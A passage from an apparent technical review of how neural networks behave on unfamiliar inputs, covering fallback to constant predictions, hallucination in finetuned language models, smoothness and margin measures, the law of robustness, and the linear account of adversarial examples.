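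Under these conditions, they prove that inputs from the training distribution have representations with a large average length, provided that there are enough training data. For OOD inputs, the theorem identifies one special direction in each layer. If the part of the OOD representations along that direction has an average length of at most ε in any one layer, the average size of the output is at most roughly

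C₀(ε + r),

where C₀ limits the combined strength of the weight matrices and r is a remainder that depends on the depth.

Kang and colleagues hypothesise that OOD inputs miss the special direction because training never optimises the network for such inputs, but the theorem does not show this. Another weakness is that the remainder r in the published bound approaches 1 as the network gets deeper, so the bound does not guarantee a small output even when ε is zero. The proof contains a tighter version that does shrink to zero, but it is derived by absorbing a fixed factor of √2 into a constant raised to the power 1/L. The theorem makes the mechanism plausible for deep networks, but the measurements are better evidence that it happens.

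A further result covers a network whose only bias is at the output. With labels of +1 and −1, the bias has the same sign as the sum of the labels of the training examples that the network classifies least decisively. If 60 of these examples are positive and 40 are negative, the bias is positive. The OCS is also positive if most labels in the whole training set are positive. The result does not determine the size of the bias. In the theory, the bias keeps growing during training, whereas the OCS for the loss in this analysis would be about 0.2 if 60% of all labels were positive.

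### Growing outputs and constant outputs

This simplified network also shows why a fallback to a constant is compatible with the proof that confidence approaches 100% along almost every ray from the origin. Without biases, doubling the input doubles the values in every layer, including the output, so the output grows without limit along any ray where it is not zero. Kang and colleagues' theorem does not cover this case because it limits the length of the input to 1.

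A single linear function shows both behaviours. Let f(x) = w·x + b, with w = (1, 0) and b = 0.5. The input (1, 0) gives an output of 1.5, and scaling it to (100, 0) gives 100.5. The input (0, 100) is as long as (100, 0) but orthogonal to w, so the output is b, or 0.5. If the training data all lie close to (1, 0), then (100, 0) and (0, 100) are both far from them, but the first has far more of the feature that the function uses than the training data, while the second has none of it.

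An input nearly orthogonal to w can show either behaviour, depending on its size. The input (0.01, 1) gives 0.51, which is almost the bias, but multiplying it by 10,000 gives 100.5. The high-confidence theorem describes the eventual behaviour along a ray, whereas Kang and colleagues used images of roughly ordinary size in their experiments.

In high dimensions, most directions are nearly orthogonal to any given w. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, so the cosine of the angle between a random direction and a fixed one is typically about 1/√3072, or 0.018. A random input therefore produces less than 2% of the response of an aligned input of the same length, and would have to be about 55 times as long to match it.

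Ziomek and colleagues use a similar argument to relate Kang and colleagues' results to their own theory of infinitely wide networks. Their proof that outputs can grow without limit uses a training set in which all inputs point in broadly similar directions. In very high dimensions, most pairs of training inputs are close to orthogonal, so this condition is rarely met. The function that determines how training points influence predictions is also almost constant for inputs of moderate size. This explanation suits centred data better than raw photographs, because pixel values are never negative, so any two photographs point in somewhat similar directions.

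Layer normalisation keeps outputs bounded, but not necessarily close to the OCS. Ziomek and colleagues trained networks to estimate age from photographs of people in four ethnic categories, then tested them on a fifth. As in their protein experiment, layer normalisation improved accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. The best design with layer normalisation explained 47% of the variance in the new group, compared with 68% in the familiar ones. Networks without it did about as well on the familiar groups but clearly worse on the new one.

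Rocha and colleagues argue that growing outputs and constant ones are the same kind of failure, because neither a network that extends its last linear piece nor one that returns a default value computes the process that generated the data. They suggest that the default is in some respects more dangerous, because a plausible value attracts less suspicion than an absurd one. For example, users may not notice a problem if an age estimator outputs 40 for every unfamiliar face. However, the error of a constant prediction stays bounded whenever the true answers are bounded.

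The constant need not be clearly related to the OCS. In the one GELU network that levelled off when fitted to x², the output approached the bias of the final layer. The OCS for this problem is 3, the average of x² between −3 and 3, but the mechanism doesn't force the bias to equal 3.

Some architectures can reach a constant in another way. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) analyses a model that predicts the label of a new table row from a set of labelled rows. The model uses attention, which gives each labelled row a weight in the prediction. If a far-off row matches none of the labelled rows better than the others, the weights are almost equal and the model averages over the whole table, so every such row gets the same prediction. The proof assumes that the weights become equal. The paper calls this the most aggressive assumption in its derivation and defends it only for models with one layer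 of attention.

### When representations grow

Kang and colleagues report two cases in which their hypothesis failed. In the first, they used the network's gradients to find small harmful changes to handwritten digits. The resulting adversarial images had a higher OOD score than ordinary test digits, but their predictions were farther from the OCS and their representations were longer in every layer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the search for a harmful change pushes the representations to align more closely with the weights. In the linear example, this would mean moving along w.

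The second failure involved a network that estimated age from face photographs. When the researchers blurred the photographs, the predictions moved towards the OCS and the representations became shorter. As they added more impulse noise, which changes scattered pixels abruptly, the predictions moved away from the OCS towards higher ages and the representations became longer. Kang and colleagues are not sure why, but they suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven skin texture, which the noise resembles, as a sign of wrinkles. They did not test this.

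The failures fit the proposed mechanism, since the predictions moved away from the OCS when the representations grew. But they also make the hypothesis harder to use. Blur and impulse noise both make a photograph less like the training data, and we can't tell from the OOD score which one will bring the prediction closer to the OCS. To predict that, we would need to know whether a change removes features the network uses or adds more of them.

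### Making the fallback a safe choice

If predictions tend towards the OCS, a designer can choose a loss whose OCS corresponds to a cautious action. Kang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by adding an option to abstain. The reward was +1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong class and 0 for abstaining. They trained a network with squared error to predict the reward for each of the 11 actions, then chose the action with the highest predicted reward.

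The ten classes are equally common, so always choosing the same class is right for 10% of the images and earns an average reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. The OCS is therefore −3.5 for each class and 0 for abstaining. For a clear photograph of a car, the network might predict a reward of 0.9 for "automobile", so it gives that answer. As noise increases, this prediction tends to fall towards −3.5. Once it drops below zero, abstaining has the highest predicted reward. If the predictions are accurate, the network starts abstaining when its probability of being right falls below 80%, because at 80% the expected reward of answering is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−4) = 0.

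An ordinary classifier never makes this switch, because its training labels are always one of the ten classes and it never learns to abstain. Even if its output reached the OCS of 10% for every class, it would still pick a class, because it always chooses the most probable answer. On unrecognisable images, its average reward would be about −3.5.

Kang and colleagues compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10 and three other image datasets. The two earned similar rewards on familiar images. As the shift increased, the reward predictor abstained more often and earned increasingly more than the classifier, which almost never abstained. The gap between them was large compared with the gap between the reward predictor and an ideal policy.

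That ideal policy used an ordinary classifier too. The researchers corrected its confidence using the OOD images themselves, and made it abstain whenever its confidence was below the best threshold for these rewards. An ordinary classifier's probabilities can be used to decide well when to abstain, but only with a threshold and a correction that may be unavailable in practice.

Kang and colleagues say their method is probably not the best available. It also fails when predictions don't revert to the OCS. For instance, an adversarial image could raise the predicted reward for a wrong class above zero.

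### Unfamiliar questions to language models

A language model's training includes pretraining on a very large body of text, then finetuning on a smaller set of examples that teach it how to respond. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the idea of a fallback to such models. They focused on questions that look like the finetuning examples but need facts the model did not learn in pretraining.

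They argue that such a model falls back to a different constant. When finetuning includes questions that the model has no basis for answering, the model can still reduce its loss by learning which kinds of answer go with them. The best "blind guess" minimises the average loss, as the OCS does, but only over the unfamiliar finetuning examples.

To test this, they finetuned Llama 2 7B (2023) on multiple-choice questions with the options A to D. They rated a question as unfamiliar if the pretrained model gave the correct answer a low probability. When the correct answers to the unfamiliar finetuning questions were spread evenly over the four letters, the model's predictions on new unfamiliar questions approached 25% for each letter. When half of those answers were B and half were C, the predictions approached 50% each for B and C. The answers to the familiar questions were spread evenly in both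 cases, so the familiar questions could not explain the difference.

In another experiment, with short trivia questions, they replaced the answers to unfamiliar finetuning questions with "I don't know". The finetuned model then gave this response more often as new questions became less familiar. In a control run with the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions, the model's responses did not vary with familiarity. Admitting ignorance at the right time therefore depended on which examples had the label, not only on how many did.

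The pattern also held under reinforcement learning. A correct letter earned the model +2 and a wrong one −3, so a random guess among four letters earned an average of 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75. When abstaining also earned −3, guessing was the better choice, and the model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining earned 0, it increasingly abstained on them.

For longer answers, developers often use a second model to estimate the reward, and this reward model can face unfamiliar questions too. If all the unfamiliar answers in its training data are correct, it tends to reward unfamiliar answers highly even when they are false. Kang, Wallace and colleagues found that overestimates do more harm than underestimates. They trained reward models to avoid overestimating on unfamiliar answers, then used them to train language models to write biographies and plot summaries. The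 biographies and summaries were more reliably factual than those produced with standard reward models.

Other work provides some evidence that unfamiliarity affects a language model's certainty. In a simplified setting, *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) compared a model's predictions about people in its training data with its predictions about people it had not seen. The model gave its top answer a lower probability for the unseen people and spread its predictions more widely. The paper concludes that this makes false answers detectable to some extent.

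Finetuning on unfamiliar facts can also make a model give wrong answers to questions it used to answer correctly, and this does not seem to happen mainly because the model falls back to a blind guess. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) finetuned a model on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it did not. Its accuracy on other known facts first rose to 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new ones. There was no such fall when the unknown facts were left out of the finetuning.

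Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the model forgets mainly because new facts interfere with old ones that have similar representations. When they invented facts about entities with realistic names, the model forgot more and more as they added facts, but when the names were random strings of characters, it forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. The names should not have mattered if the model had simply learned to answer every question, whether or not it knew the answer.

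## Smoothness, margins and test error

Test images come from the same source as training images, so a network's behaviour on static has little to do with its test error. How quickly its output changes between similar photographs could matter much more. If a network labels a photograph of a cat correctly and its output changes slowly, it should also be right about slightly different photographs of cats. This suggests that smoother networks should generalise better. Researchers have tested this idea on many thousands of networks and proved theorems about it, but whether it holds depends on how they define "smooth".

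### Three ways to measure smoothness

For a network with 784 pixels as inputs and ten classes as outputs, the Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives with ten rows and 784 columns. Each entry is the rate at which one output changes with one pixel. To compare networks, researchers reduce the matrix to a single number, the Jacobian norm. One version, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If every pixel receives independent noise with a small variance v, the expected squared change in the output is about v times the squared Frobenius norm. Another version, the spectral norm, is the rate of change in the most sensitive direction. Both norms describe only the immediate surroundings of one input, so neither reflects a sharp step a short distance away.

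The Lipschitz constant (the largest ratio of output change to input change) equals the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian anywhere. In a ReLU network, it is the slope of the steepest linear region. Suppose the Jacobian norm is 0.1 at every training photograph, but the network's output rises by 5 across a strip 0.01 wide between two of them. The Lipschitz constant is then at least 500, even if no real photograph ever falls near the strip, because the constant describes only the worst case. Computing it exactly is NP-hard, so researchers rely on upper and lower bounds for large networks.

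The margin is the distance from an input to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. Many papers also use the word for the difference between the two highest logits, which is better called the logit gap. A limit on how fast the logit gap can change gives a lower bound on the margin. For example, if the gap at an input is 3 and can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, the margin is at least 3/2 = 1.5.

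Multiplying all the logits by 10 makes the logit gap, the Jacobian norm and the Lipschitz constant of the logits ten times as large, but it changes no predicted class, so the margin and the test error stay the same. The slope of the probabilities also depends on this scaling. With two classes, it is p(1 − p) times the slope of the logit gap. If the gap has a slope of 2 before scaling, multiplying the logits by 10 reduces the probability's slope from 0.09 to almost zero where the gap was 3, and raises it from 0.5 to 5 on the boundary between the classes.

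The margin has a different weakness, in that it does not depend on whether the predicted label is correct. A classifier that labels every image a cat has no decision boundary, so its margins are unlimited, and its Jacobian norm and Lipschitz constant can both be zero. Smoothness can therefore be informative only about networks that also fit their training data.

### Sensitivity and the generalisation gap

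In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) compared thousands of fully connected networks on the image datasets MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In most experiments they kept only networks that classified every training image correctly, or at least 99.9% of them for CIFAR-100. This let them study the generalisation gap separately from the ability to fit the training data.

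Their main measure was the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian of the class probabilities, averaged over test images. It needs no test labels. They also tried the Jacobian of the logits, but it predicted test performance less well. A second measure counted how many times hidden units switched between their linear pieces as an input moved along a closed path. Each switch takes the input into a new linear region, so a high count means the function bends often.

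Novak and colleagues first compared how networks behave near the data and away from them. Realistic images occupy only a small part of the space of all pixel grids, and researchers often call this part the data manifold. The team trained a 20-layer digit classifier 128 times and measured how sensitive its output was to changes in the input along ellipses through this space. Along random ellipses, which almost certainly pass nowhere near a real digit, sensitivity was roughly constant. Along ellipses through three training digits, it dropped sharply near each digit. It was also higher between digits of different classes than between digits of the same class.

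Part of this drop could come from the softmax, because class probabilities that are close to 0 or 1 at the training digits are almost flat there. But the density of switches also fell, and the softmax doesn't affect those, so training had made the network itself bend less around the data.

The next experiment compared pairs of CIFAR-10 networks that differed in only one setting. In some pairs, one network was trained on the true labels and the other on random labels. Both fitted the training set perfectly, but the network with random labels had a larger Jacobian norm. This makes sense, since a network that memorises random labels must often give different answers to similar images.

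Data augmentation had the opposite effect, reducing both the generalisation gap and sensitivity. Novak and colleagues compared pairs of networks in which one network trained on pictures that had been shifted by up to four pixels and sometimes flipped. Few of the networks trained this way fitted the original training set perfectly, which could have reduced the gap on its own, but their test accuracy was higher too. The Jacobian norm also moved with the gap when the researchers replaced a saturating activation function with ReLU, and when they trained on small batches instead of the full dataset. The switch count did not move with the gap in the comparison of small and full batches.

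Finally, they varied many settings at once, including widths from 1 to 65,536 and depths from 2 to 65. Among the 2,160 networks that fitted CIFAR-10 perfectly, those with larger Jacobian norms tended to have larger generalisation gaps, and the same held on the other three datasets. The number of switches was not a useful measure for comparing networks of different sizes, because larger networks have more units that can switch. The number of parameters was also misleading, since the network with the best test accuracy had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one that could fit the data.

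The measure was less reliable for individual images. Images with the highest Jacobian norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms far below those of correctly classified ones. Novak and colleagues' explanation is that if the network gives the correct class a probability of q, the sensitivity of that probability is roughly proportional to q(1 − q). This is 0.25 when q is 0.5 but 0.0099 when q is 0.99 or 0.01, so a network is about as insensitive when it is confidently wrong as when it is confidently right.

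This approximation also suggests a less interesting reason for the correlation across networks. The average Jacobian norm partly measures how often a network makes low-confidence predictions on test images, and networks that do so more often probably make more mistakes. The switch count does not have this problem, but it was the weaker predictor. Novak and colleagues limit their conclusions to image classification, where small changes to an input rarely change the right answer, and warn against assuming the same in tasks such as weather forecasting.

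### How training and width change the Lipschitz constant

Networks usually become steeper as they learn, so smoothness alone does not determine test error. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, tracked a lower and an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant during training. The lower bound is the largest Jacobian norm at any training point, and the upper bound is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. In a network with hidden layers of 256 units, the lower bound grew by a factor of 63 and the upper bound by a factor of 66. With 65,536 units per layer, the factors were 40 and 10.

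Some of this growth is necessary, because an untrained network hardly distinguishes the classes. The growth may also come partly from a change in the scale of the logits. Once a classifier gets every training example right, it can keep reducing the cross-entropy loss by scaling up its logits, without changing any predicted label. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Khromov and Singh saw similar growth with squared error, which does not keep falling as the outputs get larger.

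The upper bound is nearly useless for deep networks. For ResNet50, a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, it was about 40 orders of magnitude above the lower bound. To see which bound was closer to the true value, Khromov and Singh looked for steeper points by blending the 1,000 images with the highest Jacobian norms. In a smaller network, ResNet18, the distribution of norms for these blends shifted upwards by less than a factor of two. They also trained a classifier with only two inputs, so they could check a million points across the whole input space. The steepest point had a slope of 144, compared with a lower bound of 136 and an upper bound of 389. It lay close to the boundary between classes, with training points nearby. The lower bound therefore seems a good estimate of the steepest slopes near the data, although it cannot rule out a narrow, steeper region that the samples missed.

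In *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023) varied width instead of training time. They trained convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers on CIFAR images, with up to 20% of the labels randomised. As the networks got wider, test error fell, rose to a peak near the width at which the network could just fit every training label, and then fell again, a pattern called double descent. The typical Jacobian norm at the training points rose until the networks could just fit the data, then fell as they became wider, so beyond that width smoother networks had lower test error. Among the narrowest networks, however, the norm rose with width while test error was still falling.

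Novak and colleagues conjectured that wider networks end up smoother because they have many ways to fit all their training data, including smooth ones, whereas a small network has few, and these may need extreme weights. This does not explain why training would find the smooth solutions.

Part of the answer may lie in how sensitive the network is to its weights. A unit multiplies a weight w by an input x, so a small change δ in the weight changes the product by δx, while the same change in the input changes it by δw. Everything that happens later in the network is the same in both cases. Gamba and colleagues use this symmetry to prove that

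(x_min² / ‖W₁‖²) · E‖∇ₓf‖² ≤ E‖∇_w f‖²,

where E is the average over the training set, x_min is the length of the shortest training input, and ‖W₁‖ is the spectral norm of the first layer's weights. The left side contains the sensitivity to inputs and the right side the sensitivity to weights. If the first layer's weights are not too large, a network whose output barely changes when its weights change must also be fairly smooth around its training inputs.

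According to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), most work has focused on bounding the Lipschitz constant, and how the constant changes during training remains an open problem.

### Comparing forty measures

A measure can correlate with generalisation in one set of networks but not in another. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested more than 40 measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks. Their main collection covered all 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations of three values for each of seven settings, such as depth, width and learning rate. They trained each network on CIFAR-10 to the same low training loss, because differences in loss would otherwise have predicted the generalisation gap.

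Each measure was scored with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation computed over all pairs of networks. A measure orders a pair correctly if the network with the larger value of the measure also has the larger gap. τ is the share of pairs ordered correctly minus the share ordered incorrectly, so a τ of 0.5 means that the measure orders 75% of pairs correctly.

A measure can get a good τ while containing very little information. For instance, a measure based only on a network's depth, which guessed randomly between networks of equal depth, would get a τ of 0.362. Jiang and colleagues therefore also calculated τ within small groups of networks that differed in one setting, then averaged the results over all seven settings to get a score they call Ψ. The depth measure gets a Ψ of only 0.11.

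| Measure | τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness: how easily small relative changes to the weights cause training errors | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Path norm: combines the weights along every path from input to output | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Variance of the gradients at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 |
| Inverse of the logit gap | 0.124 | 0.121 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Spectral bound: based on the product of the layers' spectral norms | −0.537 | −0.434 |

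The logit gap was only weakly related to generalisation. Networks with larger logit gaps tended to generalise better when depth or batch size varied, but worse when dropout (randomly switching off units during training) varied. The logit gap also depends on the scale of the logits, so this result is not a test of the margin in input space.

Networks with larger spectral bounds usually had smaller generalisation gaps, so the bound predicted the gap worse than chance. It was most consistently wrong when depth varied. This is not strong evidence against the Lipschitz constant itself, because Khromov and Singh found that a product of spectral norms can overestimate that constant by dozens of orders of magnitude in deep networks. Such a product did follow test error in the experiments of Gamba and colleagues, which varied only width and kept depth fixed.

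Sharpness scored best of the measures in the table. This fits with the inequality Gamba and colleagues proved, which links sensitivity to weights with sensitivity to inputs. But sharpness may predict generalisation for reasons unrelated to smoothness, and Jiang and colleagues did not test that connection.

Even sharpness is not reliable everywhere. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 measures derived from those of Jiang and colleagues in many separate environments, each of which varied particular training settings. Every measure always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one environment. The paper criticises averages like τ because they can conceal such failures. *Position* (2025) argues that many generalisation measures for deep learning are fragile, and its tests include the inverse margin and several versions of sharpness.

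### The law of robustness

In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved a limit on how smooth a network of a given size can be, something correlations cannot show. If a function with p parameters fits n noisy labels on d-dimensional inputs, its Lipschitz constant must be at least on the order of √(nd/p).

The proof relies on a property of high-dimensional distributions called isoperimetry, which means that smooth functions are almost constant on most of the inputs. Formally, for any bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L and any t ≥ 0,

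P(|f(x) − E[f]| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−dt² / 2cL²),

where E[f] is the average of f and c is a constant for the distribution. Points spread uniformly over a sphere of radius 1 have this property. In 784 dimensions, the squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically about 1/√784, or 1/28. The function that returns the first coordinate has a Lipschitz constant of 1, yet its values are almost all close to zero. To get outputs of around 1 and −1, we would have to multiply it by 28.

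Now give each of the n inputs a label of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and choose a function f without looking at the data. To fit the labels, f must be 1 on about half the inputs and −1 on the others. Its average cannot be close to both values. If the average is zero or higher, then −1 is at least 1 away from it, and isoperimetry limits the probability of such an output to roughly exp(−d/L²), ignoring constants. About half of the n independent inputs need this unlikely output, so the probability that f fits them all is roughly

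exp(−nd/L²).

A network can compute many functions, and training chooses among them after seeing the data. With N functions to choose from, the probability that at least one of them fits is at most N times as large, or

exp(log N − nd/L²).

This is tiny unless log N is at least about nd/L². If each of the p parameters can take 1,000 values, there are 1,000^p functions, and log N is about 7p. Rounding the parameters like this is harmless if small changes to them cause only small changes in the output. Finer rounding adds only a logarithmic factor, so log N is roughly proportional to p. A good fit therefore requires p to be at least about nd/L², or equivalently L to be at least about √(nd/p).

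The MNIST training set has n = 60,000 images of d = 784 pixels each. Leaving out the constants and treating the pixels as independent dimensions gives the following bounds.

| Parameters | Lower bound on the Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|
| p = n = 60,000 | 28 |
| p = 10n = 600,000 | 8.9 |
| p = nd ≈ 47 million | 1 |

So 60,000 parameters might be enough to fit the labels, but fitting them smoothly takes about 784 times as many.

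#### The noise assumption

Real labels are not coin tosses, so the theorem assumes only that they contain some noise. Let σ² be the average variance of the label once the input is known. For any function in the class whose mean squared training error is at most σ² − ε, the theorem gives, with high probability,

Lip(f) ≥ (ε/σ) · √(nd/p),

up to constants and logarithmic factors. Suppose the true label is +1 for a whole group of images, but 10% of the recorded labels are flipped at random. The best prediction for the group is 0.8, and its mean squared error is 0.36. To get a training error clearly below 0.36, a function has to fit some of the accidental flips, and the coin-toss argument applies to those.

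Without noise, a smooth, simple rule might produce all the labels, and a small network could learn it. The law also doesn't apply if training stops before the error falls below the noise level, and Bubeck and Sellke mention this early stopping as a possible way around the law.

#### Smooth fits that do not generalise

The bound is close to the best possible. On the sphere, the training inputs are almost all at least 1 apart, so we can place a smooth bump of radius 1 on each and set its height to that input's label. The sum of the bumps fits every label, has a moderate Lipschitz constant, and needs only n(d + 1) parameters.

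But this function does not generalise. A new random input is almost certainly more than 1 away from every training input, where all the bumps are zero, so the function predicts zero. Having many parameters makes a smooth fit possible, but neither the number of parameters nor the smoothness guarantees good predictions on new data.

The law also covers only a function's steepest slope. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit all the labels with an exponentially small average squared gradient, so the law gives no lower limit for averages like the one Novak and colleagues measured.

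#### From spheres to images

Natural images are not spread evenly over a sphere, and neighbouring pixels are far from independent. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law still holds if d is the effective dimension of the data. Estimates of the effective dimension of MNIST are slightly above 10. With an effective dimension of 15, the bound at p = n would be only 3.9.

They compared the law with earlier experiments in which researchers trained MNIST classifiers to resist small worst-case changes. Accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. For effective dimensions between 15 and 150, the law predicts that smooth fits need between one and ten million parameters. For ImageNet, they estimated that robust models would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, whereas the robustly trained networks of 2021 had at most about a billion.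 They call these comparisons highly speculative, because the experiments measured accuracy under attack on new images, while the theorem relates training error to the Lipschitz constant.

Later papers relax the assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) studies distributions that don't satisfy isoperimetry. Bubeck and Sellke had assumed that the weights are not extremely large, and *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) studies two-layer networks without this limit. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers functions with several outputs and training examples that depend on one another.

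### A law for classifiers

The law of robustness is awkward to apply to classification, since multiplying the logits by 10 changes the Lipschitz constant but not the classifier. The predicted class itself has no useful Lipschitz constant, because it jumps from one label to another at the boundary. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, therefore replaced the Lipschitz constant with the expected margin, which they call class stability:

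S(f) = E[distance from x to the nearest point that f labels differently].

If half of all images are 0.2 from the boundary and half are 0.6 from it, the class stability is the average, 0.4. Some images can be very close to a boundary even when the average is high, so high class stability doesn't guarantee that every prediction will stay the same when an image changes slightly.

Their main theorem limits how well a set of stable classifiers can fit random labels. For n inputs with random labels, the classifier in the set that agrees best with the labels gets a score from 0 for chance to 1 for a perfect fit. The average of this score over many random labellings is essentially the set's Rademacher complexity. By a standard result, with high probability, no classifier in the set has a generalisation gap larger than this complexity plus a term that shrinks as 1/√n.

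For a finite set of two-class classifiers that all have a class stability above S, von Berg and colleagues prove that the Rademacher complexity is at most a constant times the largest of

1/√n, (√c / S) · √(p/nd), and 2 exp(−dS² / 8c).

Here c is the isoperimetry constant and p is the logarithm of the number of classifiers, which is used in place of the parameter count. The theorem assumes isoperimetry, p ≥ n and some mild conditions on the shape of the classes. When the middle term is the largest, doubling the stability halves the bound, as would reducing p by three quarters.

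The same theorem also implies a law of robustness. Suppose no classifier in the set has a true error below 10%, but one has a training error of 4%. Its generalisation gap is then at least six percentage points, so the bound on the gap must be at least that large, which is only possible if S is small. In general, a classifier whose training error is below the lowest achievable true error has a class stability of at most the order of √(p/nd), or of 1/√d if that is larger.

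In the MNIST example, ignoring constants, this is 1/28 when p = n and 1 when p = nd. Random points on a sphere of radius 1 are about 1.4 apart, so with p = n the average image would be about a fortieth of that distance from an image with a different label.

The result for finite sets does not carry over directly to networks whose weights vary continuously. For example, the classifier that takes the sign of w·tanh(x) reverses all its answers when w changes from 0.001 to −0.001, although it has only one boundary point and so is very stable. To deal with this, von Berg and colleagues divide the average size of the score that decides the class by the Lipschitz constant of that score. Multiplying the score by 10 does not change this ratio, because both numbers grow tenfold. The ratio is never larger than the class stability, and a similar law holds for it.

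#### The width experiments

The researchers then measured both quantities in real networks. They trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with widths from 128 to 2,048, and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with widths from 128 to 1,024. All the networks they compared reached at least 99% training accuracy. To estimate an image's margin, they searched for a change to the image that altered its predicted label, increasing the permitted size of the change until they found one. This can overestimate the margin, because the search may miss a smaller change.

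In the fully connected CIFAR-10 networks, class stability and the normalised score both rose with width and then levelled off, much as test accuracy did. The size of the weights followed test accuracy much less closely. Class stability also rose with width in the convolutional networks and in MNIST networks whose units output only 0 or 1.

These experiments support the idea that wider networks have larger margins, but each curve covers only four or five widths, and width could affect margins and test accuracy separately. Test accuracy in the fully connected CIFAR-10 networks was also only about 50%. Von Berg and colleagues overstate an earlier result when they cite Jiang and colleagues as finding that the margin was one of the few measures consistently correlated with generalisation. Jiang and colleagues found a weak correlation for the logit gap, and it had the wrong sign when dropout or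 weight decay varied.

The theory assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution. Von Berg and colleagues note that resistance to small changes is related to out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation, but that their results give no explicit bound on OOD error. A classifier could have wide margins around ordinary photographs and still mislabel most sketches.

### From correlation to cause

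The theorems prove that small models cannot fit noisy labels smoothly. Von Berg and colleagues list whether large models will do so after ordinary training as an open question. They cite mixed results for a related regression problem, where large size is sufficient in one simplified model of neural networks but not in another. It is also unknown whether gradient descent tends to find classifiers with high class stability.

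The evidence that smoothness lowers test error in trained networks is mostly correlational. Jiang and colleagues describe two possible explanations for such a correlation. A training setting may change a measure such as smoothness, which may in turn change the generalisation gap, or the setting may change both separately. For example, data augmentation could make a network less sensitive and also teach it that a shifted car is still a car. The second effect alone might account for the better test accuracy.

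To look for the first kind of explanation, Jiang and colleagues tested how much information each measure added about the gap once they knew up to two of the training settings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the version of sharpness in the table scored 0.054, the logit gap 0.005 and random guesses 0.0001. The test was a step towards a causal analysis, but it controlled for at most two of the seven settings at a time.

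An experiment could change smoothness directly instead. For example, multiplying the logits by 10 makes their Lipschitz constant ten times larger but doesn't change which images the network gets right, so the constant by itself has no effect on accuracy. Changing the margin is harder. Researchers can add a penalty for small margins to the training loss, but Jiang and colleagues warn that this may make training more difficult. Ordinary training may also already favour large margins, in which case the penalty would have little effect even if margins mattered.

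More convincing evidence would come from comparing networks that have the same architecture, training data and training loss, but whose margins were changed by several unrelated methods. If the generalisation gap shrank by a similar amount whichever method widened the margins, the margin would be the most likely cause. If only some of the methods shrank the gap, the cause would more likely be something else that those methods changed.

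## Sharp transitions between flat regions

A classifier with wide margins must still change its output somewhere between a cat and a dog, either gradually or abruptly. The average slope can be the same in both cases. For x between −1 and 1, the functions x and tanh(100x) both rise from −1 to 1, almost exactly in the case of tanh(100x), so both have an average slope of 1. But x has this slope everywhere, while tanh(100x) has a slope of 100 at x = 0 and below 1 on 97% of the interval, so it looks flatter than the straight line at most randomly chosen points.

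A function can therefore be smooth on average and still change abruptly. Whether trained networks behave like this is a question for experiments.

### Adversarial examples without any jumps

If a linear function has enough inputs, a change too small for a person to notice can switch its answer from "cat" to "dog". Adversarial examples, in which such a change fools a neural network, are a common reason for doubting that networks are smooth, but they don't show that the learned function jumps at that point.

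If a linear function of 10,000 pixels has weights that are all either 0.01 or −0.01, an attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.01 can raise the output by up to 1. The attacker does this by raising every pixel with a positive weight and lowering every pixel with a negative one, so that each pixel adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the output. If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the output typically moves by only √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01.

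If the output is the score for "cat" minus the score for "dog" and it equals 0.5, the attacker can reverse the answer, while random noise of the same size almost never will. In this example, the worst change shifts the output 100 times as much as a typical random one. For n weights of equal size the ratio is √n, which is 1,000 for an image with a million numbers.

The Lipschitz constant of this function is only 1. The attack can change the output by 1 because changing 10,000 pixels by 0.01 each moves the image a Euclidean distance of 1. A person doesn't notice this change, and it is small compared with the distance between photographs. Two photographs that differ by 0.3 at every pixel are 30 apart, but if those differences are unrelated to the weights, the outputs typically differ by about 0.3. The attack therefore has more than three times the effect over a thirtieth of the distance.

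So an adversarial example shows that a decision boundary is close to the input in some direction, but not that the output changes sharply there. The linear calculation doesn't rule out sharp changes in real networks. To look for them, researchers have to follow the output along a path from one input to another.

### From one prompt to another

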